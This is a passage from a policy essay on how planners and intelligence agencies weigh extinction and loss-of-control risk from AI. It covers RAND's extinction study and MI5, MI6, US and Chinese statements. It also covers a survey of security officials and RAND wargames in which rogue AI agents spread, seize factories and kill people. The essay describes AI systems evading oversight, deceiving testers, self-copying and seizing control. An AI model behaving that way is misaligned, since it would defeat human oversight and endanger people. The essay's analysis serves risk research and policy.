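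Whatever part it played in the war, Cheney's doctrine is a bad rule because it discards the probability of an attack when that probability ought to restrain the response. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 500,000 people, and that a war to prevent it would kill 100,000. The expected loss from the attack is 5,000 lives, so the war would kill twenty times as many people as it could be expected to save. If the government treats the attack as certain, the same war seems to save a net 400,000 lives.

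Applied to AI, the rule would require a government both to race to build superintelligence and to stop. It would have to race because there is at least a 1 per cent chance that a rival will use it to dominate everyone else, and stop because, on many estimates, there is at least a 1 per cent chance that whoever wins will lose control of the system.

Bostrom's argument multiplies the loss by its probability, which should make it safer than the doctrine, but this provides almost no restraint when the loss is everyone alive. A one in 80,000 chance of human extinction comes to 100,000 expected deaths, the same as the war in the example. An official who believed that a war would remove the danger could therefore justify it at a probability far lower than Cheney's. The official would also have to count the chance that the war would fail or turn nuclear, and those probabilities are just as hard to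 check.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND tried to study extinction without estimating its probability. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI system could kill everyone by any of three means, and left aside whether it would want to.

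Vermeer writes that even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, because people are too numerous and too spread out.

The team could not rule out that an AI could cause human extinction with engineered diseases. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to find and kill the groups that had isolated themselves. It would also have to keep its power supply running after most of the engineers were dead.

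The clearest threat came from certain industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make the planet uninhabitable. According to the extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers called this a true extinction threat and said it might disprove their hypothesis. They were unsure what AI would contribute, since people could make the gases without it.

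They concluded that an AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human help. Vermeer thinks someone might create such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety, most of which would be worthwhile anyway.

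The study is useful to planners because it gives them specific things to guard instead of a vague fear. A government that had never thought about AI could read it and start monitoring the production of fluorinated gases. But the method can only find dangers and cannot rule them out. If three researchers fail to think of a way to kill everyone, that is weak evidence about what a much cleverer system could devise.

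The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, made this objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* and added a better one, that conquerors rarely kill everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system would therefore need far less destructive power to take control than to exterminate humanity, and once in control it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

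The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the country, and the Allied one, which liberated it five years later. Even so, the objection points to a gap in RAND's study, because existential risk includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. The researchers also claim that extinction would have to be deliberate, partly because an AI system would need to hide the work from human observers. If people had already lost control, the system would have less to hide, and might wipe them out as a side effect of something else, as in Bostrom's story of the giant calculator.

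### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If expected loss is all that matters, a large enough loss can justify acting on any probability, however small. Philosophers call an extreme case of this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. In the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger promises a reward so vast that handing over your wallet seems worthwhile, even though he is almost certainly lying.

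A defence ministry might face a version of Pascal's mugging. Suppose a contractor asks for £100 million for a device that he says will prevent human extinction, and officials think there is a one in a billion chance that he is right. If they count only the eight billion people now alive, the device would save eight lives in expectation, and the ministry can spend the money better. If they count Bostrom's 10^16 future people, it would save ten million, and the ministry should pay. By the same reasoning it should also pay the next contractor, who would have an incentive to exaggerate because bigger claims get more money. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp list reliance on expected value among the field's weaknesses, and they are right at least where probabilities are this small.

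One answer is to require the contractor to explain how the extinction would happen and how the device would stop it, in enough detail for someone to look for mistakes. Official methods already do this. The CIA's technique requires pathways, the British one requires a plausible scenario, and RAND's study consisted almost entirely of such explanations. The argument about AI meets this standard much better than the contractor's does, since researchers can already study some of its steps, such as deception. The weakness of the test is that adding detail makes a story sound more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to be true.

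A planner can also discount weak evidence. Suppose officials start by giving a claim like the contractor's a one in a billion chance of being true. A clever argument that is ten times more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false should only raise that probability to about one in a hundred million. The size of the promised benefit should not change it at all. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't settle the dispute about AI, because people disagree about the starting probability. Someone who sees superintelligence as one more technology will start very low, while someone who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species will start higher. Directive 203 requires analysts to disclose how good their evidence is, but has no rule for lowering a probability because the evidence is poor.

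It is simpler to set a threshold below which a risk is ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and men of that age do not fear dying that day. Britain's older entry requirement of one in 100,000 a year works in much the same way. The American scale has something like a threshold at 1 per cent, though probably nobody intended it as one, and it is much too high for a danger to all of humanity.

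Any threshold produces odd results for probabilities close to it. If a government ignores a thousand separate dangers that each have a one in 200,000 chance of happening this year, it is ignoring a total chance of about 0.5 per cent. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that a similar difficulty arises even without a fixed threshold. Suppose someone is offered a series of trades, each of which makes a prize ten times larger and the chance of winning it 0.1 per cent smaller. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of winning anything is less than one in a thousand billion billion. Avoiding that outcome requires turning down one of the trades, and there is no obvious point at which to do so.

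An arbitrary threshold for ignoring small probabilities is less of a problem for planners than for philosophers, since planners already set arbitrary limits, such as speed limits. The threshold should apply to the probability of the danger, not to the reduction each measure achieves. One extra inspector might lower the chance of a catastrophe by only one in a million, but if that were a reason not to hire the inspector, no government would ever hire any.

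Most published estimates for AI are well above all these thresholds except the American one. The charge of Pascal's mugging is therefore an objection to the astronomical version of the argument, which is meant to hold even for minute probabilities. The modest version uses probabilities that are large enough to matter, but nobody knows whether to believe them.

Planners can get some help from break-even analysis, a homeland security method for calculating how likely a danger must be for a measure to pay for itself. In a hypothetical example, Britain values each of its 70 million lives at £2 million, roughly the figure its transport officials use, and does not count lives elsewhere.

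| Measure | Cost | Effect on the chance of extinction | Worthwhile if that chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and research | £1 billion | Cuts it by a tenth | 0.007% |
| A long pause in AI development | £1 trillion | Cuts it by half | 1.4% |

The effects of the measures are also guesses, and a measure that does nothing is not worth adopting however likely extinction is. But the table shows where the disagreement about probabilities matters. Officials who put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and officials who put it at 10 per cent can agree to fund the inspections, though they would have to settle which estimate was right before they could agree on the pause.

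## What intelligence agencies have officially assessed

Officials who cannot agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe may look to intelligence agencies for guidance. Public statements from the United States, Britain and China commonly include warnings about people using AI to do harm and about foreign states gaining an advantage from it. Warnings that people might lose control of AI are less common, and official mentions of human extinction are rare. News reports often fail to distinguish between these warnings, so one about terrorists using AI can be mistaken for one about losing control of it.

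### The White House in 2016

The clearest early American position came from policy advisers rather than intelligence agencies. In October 2016 a committee of President Obama's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee fairly summarised the argument that a superintelligent machine might emerge when one machine designed a more intelligent one, which would design another, until people could no longer understand or control the result and were "extinct at worst". It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

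The committee agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not fears about general AI were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for research on the longer term. This advice was reasonable when nobody was close to building such a system. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether a company may train its next model, because that decision depends on whether the fears are justified.

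Obama made a similar point in an interview with *Wired* the same month. He imagined someone giving an algorithm the single job of penetrating the nuclear codes and launching missiles. He told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", and to worry instead about hostile people breaking into computer systems. He thought this was not very different from the cybersecurity work they already did.

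James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had included AI in his annual threat assessment that February. Most of his concerns were about foreign weapons, cyberattacks and lost jobs, but he also mentioned accidents and noted that unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms had already caused large swings in the stock market. American intelligence therefore recognised a decade ago that AI could do damage without an enemy causing it, though only on a scale from which markets recover.

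### Global Trends 2040

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who report to the director of national intelligence, used to publish a long-range outlook about every four years. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, includes a short passage on existential risks that lists "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war, much like the list in Bostrom's 2002 paper. The analysts wrote that advances in technology might create more such threats. They called these threats improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommended working on resilience in advance.

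This is good evidence that American intelligence analysts were using the language of existential risk before ChatGPT existed, but poor evidence that any of them had assessed the risk from AI. The analysts gave no probability and did not explain how an AI system might get out of control. They used "existential" for threats that could damage life on a global scale, which would include a catastrophe that humanity could recover from. Resilience would help with such a catastrophe, but not with an irreversible loss of control. The council also made clear that the report was its own view and not the agreed position of the intelligence agencies.

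The unit responsible for the report, the Strategic Futures Group, no longer exists. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced its closure in August 2025. Her office accused it of pursuing a partisan agenda and said its draft of the next edition broke professional standards of analysis. The closure removed the analysts whose job was to look twenty years ahead, although the objections were not about AI.

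### A warning the government paid for

In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American company, to study the risks of advanced AI under a $250,000 contract. Gladstone published its report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024, after speaking to more than 200 people in government, AI companies and elsewhere.

Gladstone described two main dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it. In the worst case, it wrote, these could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". It also asked people at leading AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, and Gladstone admitted that the estimates were informal and probably biased. Its recommendations included making it illegal to train a model with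 more than a certain amount of computing power.

The report opens with a notice that it does not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. Headlines that called it "government-commissioned" were accurate but easy to misread. Departments commission studies from outsiders partly to hear opinions they have not adopted. The contract shows that somebody in the State Department thought the subject worth spending $250,000 on, but Gladstone's conclusions have no more official standing than those of any other consultant.

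### The annual threat assessments

The annual threat assessment, which the director of national intelligence presents to Congress, is the closest thing to a shared public view from the American intelligence agencies. In the 2023 edition, the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than governments and companies could set rules and prevent dangerous outcomes. By 2025 they were more concerned with China, which they thought almost certainly had a strategy to overtake the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also expected the Chinese armed forces to use language models to write fake news and imitate people online.

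Ken Klippenstein, an American journalist who covers the national security agencies, argued in September 2026 that these agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats. The 2023 and 2025 editions support his argument. Propaganda, cyberattacks and competition with China all predate modern AI, and the agencies mainly say that AI makes them worse.

Klippenstein is right about what the agencies emphasise in public, but the absence of a warning about loss of control does not show that they have studied the risk and dismissed it. The assessments deal mainly with the coming year, so analysts who thought that AI might escape control in five years would have little reason to include it. The 2025 edition also arranges threats by enemy, from criminals and terrorists to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and an AI system acting against the wishes of its American makers would not belong in any of those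 chapters.

### MI5 and "one last risk"

British intelligence chiefs have been more direct. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gives an annual public speech on threats to the country. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) covered terrorism, Russia, Iran and China before AI, which he introduced as "one last risk I can't ignore".

He began with misuse, saying that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and that hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. He then described how MI5 itself uses AI, for example to find the one image with a gun in it in a large collection. He turned only after that to a possible future danger from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

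The passage on loss of control is about 150 words long, and much of it is cautious. He said he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario and was generally optimistic about technology. He said the public would expect MI5, the electronic intelligence agency GCHQ and the government's AI Security Institute to be thinking about the problem already. He gave no probability or date, and did not mention extinction.

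In one remark, however, McCallum departed from the way MI5 usually assesses threats. He said that AI might never "mean" harm but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. The official terrorism threat level depends partly on what terrorists intend, but here the head of MI5 accepted that the agency could treat something as a threat even if it had no intent at all. Eshelman and Derrick had tried to make the same point to American officers ten years earlier.

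According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the House of Lords in January 2026 that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity, and asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He quoted the sentence from McCallum's speech, and thanked ControlAI, which campaigns on the subject, for help in preparing his own. McCallum had not made as strong a claim about superintelligence. Lord Fairfax was free to go further, but his speech does not count as a second official warning.

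The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. It also cited a December 2025 finding by the AI Security Institute that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade control were improving. Nobody knew how fast they would improve, or whether AI systems would use them. These two unknowns resemble the capability and intent that a threat analyst looks for in a terrorist group. The institute can test AI systems for capability more easily than for intent.

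### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum went further on 13 October 2026, saying that history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). Reuters' summary of the speech, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), separates this from his warnings about misuse and describes it as a risk from AI itself.

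The word "actor" is a change from the previous year. In 2025 McCallum spoke of systems that might slip out of human control without meaning any harm. A year later he described something that could out-think its opponents, which is much closer to how MI5 talks about a foreign intelligence service. This makes the danger easier for security officers to grasp, but it may also mislead them, because a foreign service has headquarters, a budget and a government that can call it off.

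He still gave misuse much attention. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and AI-enabled drones added a new problem. His greatest concern about misuse was that people would use AI to make biological weapons, including new pathogens. That had not happened yet, and one expert Constantin quotes thinks the more immediate danger comes from states and well-funded groups. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London argued that AI amplifies expertise people already have, and other specialists point out that materials and equipment are hard to obtain.

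In the same speech, McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre. It sits inside MI5, with help from specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute. MI5 already had two such centres, for terrorism and for threats from states. McCallum said the new one would "separate the bluster from the realities".

The centre's choice of partners suggests that it will cover more than one kind of danger. Crime and cybersecurity officials mostly deal with people who misuse technology, while the AI Security Institute also studies whether models deceive their testers or try to escape. How the centre divides its time between misuse and loss of control will matter more than its name. Misuse will bring a steady flow of arrests and urgent cases, but there may be little to show for loss of control except test results until something goes badly wrong.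 The centre did have some real material to start with, however. On the day of McCallum's speech, OpenAI told a parliamentary committee that more incidents of AI systems going rogue might come to light.

McCallum also said that the centre would give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments did not offer ministers competing views. That is sensible when the dispute is over a fact, such as whether a terrorist used a chatbot, but riskier when it is over a probability that nobody can check. Ministers who hear one agreed estimate of the chance of losing control might not learn that half the experts who produced it thought it ten times too high. American rules require analysts to consider alternatives for this reason, and a single assessment can also include them if the experts report how far they disagree.

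Security specialists outside government sometimes overlook the warning about AI itself. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, reviewed the speech for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*. She welcomed the new centre because of what AI could do in the hands of "bad actors", such as the fake newsreader made by supporters of Islamic State. That emphasis is natural given her expertise, but it also shows how an institution can approve of the centre while taking up only the more familiar half of its work, the misuse of AI by people.

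### The head of MI6 in Doha

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, and former head of its technology branch, devoted much of a rare public speech to AI. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) told the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, that technological change was "accelerating the pace and scale of every threat". Klippenstein attributes almost exactly the same view to the American agencies.

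Metreweli also described recursive self-improvement, or AI automating AI research, as "imminent". She said mechanisms were needed to ensure that AI's capabilities did not surge beyond people's ability to oversee or control them. Narayanan, who views AI as a normal technology, treats recursive self-improvement as a possible exception to that view.

The MI6 chief's most alarming phrase, "potentially catastrophic risks", referred to the misuse of AI. Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) links the risks to AI in general in its headline, but the longer quotation in The Jerusalem Post's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI threats* shows that those MI6 was tracking were all forms of misuse. AI might make it easier to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, to attack essential services, or to break the cryptography on which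 the economy depends. She gave no comparable description of how bad a loss of control would be.

"Imminent" is also hard for a planner to use, because it is not a term on any probability scale and could mean next month or the year after next. Metreweli did not explain what evidence MI6 had. She said that the service was working "with the labs", which suggests that some of its knowledge comes from the companies, so her warning may not be fully independent of theirs.

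In *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release*, Constantin (2026) reports that the MI6 chief asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine their models before release, because "released models cannot be recalled". That is true of models that anyone can download, and testing before release is a good precaution against misuse. It would do less about recursive self-improvement, since a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing either. To address that risk, inspectors would have to see what happens inside the laboratory.

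She also said that the AI Security Institute receives the equivalent of 0.004 per cent of global spending on AI, or £4 for every £100,000. The institute has to find faults in systems on which companies have spent billions, although a public institute does not need to match the spending of the industry it examines.

On China, she said that the two sides had to work together so that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control". *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI 'Crisis Hotlines' With China* (Pearl, 2026) quotes her suggestion that countries which disagree about much else could still agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and testing. A year earlier, McCallum had accused China of cyber espionage and of trying to obtain British technology in secret, though he too saw security reasons for maintaining a serious relationship. The two chiefs' positions are compatible, because hotlines are meant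 for governments that do not trust each other.

### What Chinese officials say about control

China's intelligence agencies publish less about their judgements. The Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian agency, posts warnings on social media. Those about AI have included leaks of secret data and false material planted in companies' training data, and they focus on foreign spies and careless users. Chinese statements about AI escaping control come from technical bodies and political leaders.

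The most explicit Chinese statement is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national committee on cybersecurity standards published in September 2024. Its long list of risks includes discrimination and disruption of the social order, and ends with AI becoming uncontrollable in the future. The committee described systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Western AI safety researchers warn of similar behavior, though the argument about misalignment does not require self-awareness.

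A second version, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's main principles and referred to risks that could threaten humanity's survival and development. This is closer to the idea of existential risk than anything in the British speeches or the American threat assessments. But the framework is guidance, and it does not estimate how likely these risks are.

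China's leaders use more general language. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to a car's brakes, which a driver needs before stepping on the accelerator. In April, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable".

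"Controllable" is ambiguous in these statements. Chinese officials have long used "secure and controllable" for technology that foreign companies and governments cannot interfere with, and the Party also wants chatbots that do not contradict it. A leader who calls for controllable AI may therefore be thinking of American chips or political dissent. The passage about machines seizing power can only refer to loss of control, so it is much better evidence that Chinese officials have considered that risk.

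### Which warnings are common

| Statement | Misuse by people | Rivalry between states | Loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Yes | Minor | Described, then set aside | Described, then set aside |
| *Global Trends 2040*, 2021 | Yes | Yes | "Runaway AI" in a list | Threats to life on a global scale |
| Gladstone, 2024 (not a government view) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the worst case |
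| US threat assessments, 2023 and 2025 | Yes | Yes, above all in 2025 | General warnings at most | No |
| MI5 speech, 2025 | Yes | Minor | Yes, as a possible future risk | No |
| MI5 speech, 2026 | Yes | Minor | Yes, as an actor smarter than people | None reported |
| MI6 speech, 2026 | Yes | Minor | Yes, linked to self-improving AI | None reported |
| Chinese frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Yes | Minor | Yes, in detail | Threats to human survival, in 2025 |

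All the agencies discuss misuse, as one would expect from institutions that exist to stop hostile people. They differ more on rivalry and loss of control. In their annual assessments, the American agencies have written much more about China's progress than about control, while the British chiefs have done the reverse, at least on AI. Critics of the race would predict this difference, since they expect the governments closest to a decisive advantage to be the most attracted to the argument about power. Britain has no company competing for first place in AI, so it loses little by asking the leaders to be careful.

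China does not fit this explanation well, because it is competing for the lead and yet its technical bodies have described loss of control in more detail than any other country's. One possible reason is that such statements commit it to little, since the framework is voluntary, and support its claim to a larger part in writing international rules. Another is that the Party dislikes the idea of anything it cannot control. These motives are compatible with sincere concern, and public documents cannot show how much each matters.

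The British statements have also become firmer. McCallum spoke of a potential future risk in October 2025, and fourteen months later Metreweli said the process that might bring it about was imminent. Two people's speeches are a small sample, and neither chief said what had changed their service's assessment. Still, the shift is what one would expect if the agencies had been paying attention to AI's progress over that year.

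### Public words and secret judgements

An intelligence agency's public statements may differ from what it tells ministers. The American estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 is a notorious case. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version had left out many of the qualifications in the secret one and had played down the agencies' disagreements. Readers of the public version could not have known how uncertain some analysts were.

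Public statements also have political uses. Metreweli said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies, to seek a global agreement on AI. In the same week Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might advance beyond human control, and revealed that attackers had used it against the department that pays Britain's benefits. A speech from the head of MI6 about the need for international cooperation helped him. In Washington, a director of national intelligence who serves a president determined to beat China has a reason to write about China. Analysts will also have learned from Gabbard's closure of the Strategic Futures Group that forecasts can be politically risky.

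In public, an agency might exaggerate a danger to win money or new powers, as securitization theory would suggest, or it might stay silent about its best evidence. If MI6 learned that a foreign laboratory had briefly lost control of one of its AI systems, it would have to protect its source, and any public speech would probably be no more specific than the one Metreweli gave.

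## What security officials say in surveys and do in exercises

The head of an intelligence agency speaks for the agency and usually has to say what the government will accept. Confidential surveys let officials give their own opinions, and exercises make them choose what to do in an invented crisis. Researchers have now run both on advanced AI, mostly with Americans.

### What the survey found

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST sent 350 invitations, found respondents through professional networks and recommendations, and offered $150 to anyone who finished. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of those had worked in the Defense Department.

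| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Median 2032; 80 per cent expected it by 2035 |
| When will superintelligence follow? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 per cent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 per cent of respondents said at least 10 per cent |
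| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1 per cent |
| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35 per cent said below 1 per cent; 26 per cent said 5 per cent or more; 24 per cent were too uncertain to say |

Respondents also ranked their top three AI threats to US national security. Seventy-two per cent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next with 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI tied for third, with 39 per cent each. Intelligence agencies also address misuse most consistently in their public statements.

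### Why losing control seems survivable

Eighty-seven per cent of respondents saw at least a one in ten chance of AI operating outside human control within a decade, which is the hazard that worries AI safety researchers. But most rejected the higher estimates of the risk of extinction. The machine-learning researchers in the survey that Bengio cites were much more pessimistic.

Someone who gave the median answer of 33 per cent for loss of control and put extinction at 1 per cent would expect only about one loss of control in 33 to end in extinction, even if every extinction began with a loss of control.

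The dates may explain part of the gap. The median respondent expected superintelligence in 2038, about two years after the ten-year period ends. Many of those who expected AI to slip out of control were therefore probably thinking of less capable systems, which people would have a better chance of stopping. This can't explain all of it, because the question about extinction covered 50 years. On the median forecast, superintelligence would exist for almost four of those decades, and most respondents still thought humanity would very probably survive.

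The wording probably affected the answers too. "Outside human control" could mean that people have lost control for good, or that an AI agent has broken out of a test and attacked a real website for an afternoon. Developers disclosed several incidents of the second kind within weeks of the survey closing. A respondent thinking of such an incident could reasonably have answered 90 per cent without being especially worried. The answers clustered towards the two extremes, as one would expect if respondents understood the question differently.

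The question about a catastrophe also did not distinguish loss of control from misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus that kills 10 million people. Most respondents regarded misuse as a leading threat, so the 26 per cent figure is poor evidence of how many fear a catastrophic loss of control. The questions about the worst outcomes covered only deaths, so they left out a permanent loss of control that people survive.

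The question format may have widened the gap between the answers. Respondents typed their own number for loss of control but chose from ranges for catastrophe and extinction. Seeing "below 1 per cent" among the options reminds people that they can give a very small answer, a reminder they don't get when filling in a blank box.

Someone who answers below 1 per cent may still take the risk seriously, because even a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction would be more than enough to justify inspecting AI companies. But that range also includes people who think the chance is zero, so the survey cannot show how many respondents accept even the modest version of the argument about existential risk.

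### How many think the risk is too high

In the survey's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, say that IST was looking for a "Compton Constant" for AI, like the limit that Arthur Compton supposedly set for the atomic bomb. They report that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable.

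The 61 per cent that IST reports is 34 of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Those 34 are less than a third of everyone who took part. They include 25 people who put the risk above their own limit and nine who put it in the same range as their limit. The other 22 put it below. Some of the nine may not be worried at all, because someone who thought the risk was below 1 per cent, and would accept a risk below 1 per cent, would count as having reached the limit.

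IST's finding is weaker than its foreword suggests. Even so, 25 people from national security think the chance of AI killing 10 million people is higher than society should accept, and officials would take notice if that many specialists said the same about a new reactor design.

### Who chose to answer

IST's respondents were not a random sample of security officials. All were based in the United States, and 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who considered the subject overhyped had little reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questionnaire. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have wanted to sound responsible.

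The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey and partnered with IST on the project. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, though they could still influence the survey's questions.

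These biases would probably raise estimates of danger, so they cast more doubt on the 33 per cent figure for loss of control than on the low figures for extinction. If most of a group that takes AI unusually seriously puts the chance of extinction below 1 per cent, the average security official probably would not put it higher.

One weakness of the threat ranking is that everyone saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. But misuse led by 21 percentage points, and the order is unlikely to account for all of that. Another weakness is that the question was about threats to US national security, a term that fits a hostile state or terrorist group better than a danger to all of humanity.

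### Officials who reject the idea of AGI

Some respondents objected to the questions. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy." Another argued that the government can improve its security capabilities without taking a view on whether AGI is coming. Others suspected AI companies of changing the definitions to attract investment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this group a "vocal minority" but do not say how large it was.

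Someone can reject the idea of AGI and still take AI's risks seriously. One respondent thought that people were vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating its risks. Many precautions also do not depend on a theory of AGI. For example, 96 per cent of respondents said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is sensible whether AI turns out to be highly capable or unreliable.

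A planner could drop the term and track specific abilities instead, such as whether a model can copy itself or break into computers without help. That would avoid much of the argument about definitions, but a list of today's worrying abilities might leave out those that only a much more capable system would have.

### A crisis with no obvious culprit

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act out a meeting of senior officials who must advise the president. Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and RAND now counts hundreds of such simulations. A session lasts two hours and is usually set 12 to 18 months in the future. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion while RAND's staff take notes.

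*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of an exercise about losing control of AI. In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computers around the world, have begun to seize factories, and communicate with nobody.

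The four sessions had 50 players. Seven were current or former senior officials of the rank that attends such meetings, ten were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last session consisted entirely of people with government experience.

In the first half of the exercise, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move near Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI system acting alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down computer networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so players also looked for steps that would be right in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect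 data centres.

Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they treated the agents as an enemy, and all four groups wanted to counterattack. Their proposals ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Players asked for rules of engagement and for a psychological analysis of the AI's intentions, much as they might for a foreign leader. Security planners can evidently think about a rogue AI much as they think about other adversaries, at least once it has attacked.

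Players at first thought China might be responsible for the crisis. They later saw it as a necessary partner, but still worried that it and other states might take advantage of the crisis, and wanted ways to deter them. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before any emergency.

Most of their other requests concerned survival and recovery, such as the ability to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and backup systems for food, finance and health care. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that widely. This supports doing the most important work before anyone builds such a system.

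At least some players in every session also wanted plans to keep developing AI during the attack, because they expected to need it for defence. A government that lost control of one AI system might therefore hurry to build another. That could be the right decision if the new system was reliable, but officials would have little time to check its reliability during an emergency.

### A crisis with a rival

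*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of an exercise about a race to AGI. Players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

In this exercise, players who worried less about threats to humanity than about falling behind China recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

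The sessions give some support to critics who expect security institutions to start a race, because some players responded mainly to the argument about power. But other players heard the same news and argued for restraint. This suggests that much would depend on which advisers were present, and presidents can choose advisers who already agree with them.

### Crises caused by people

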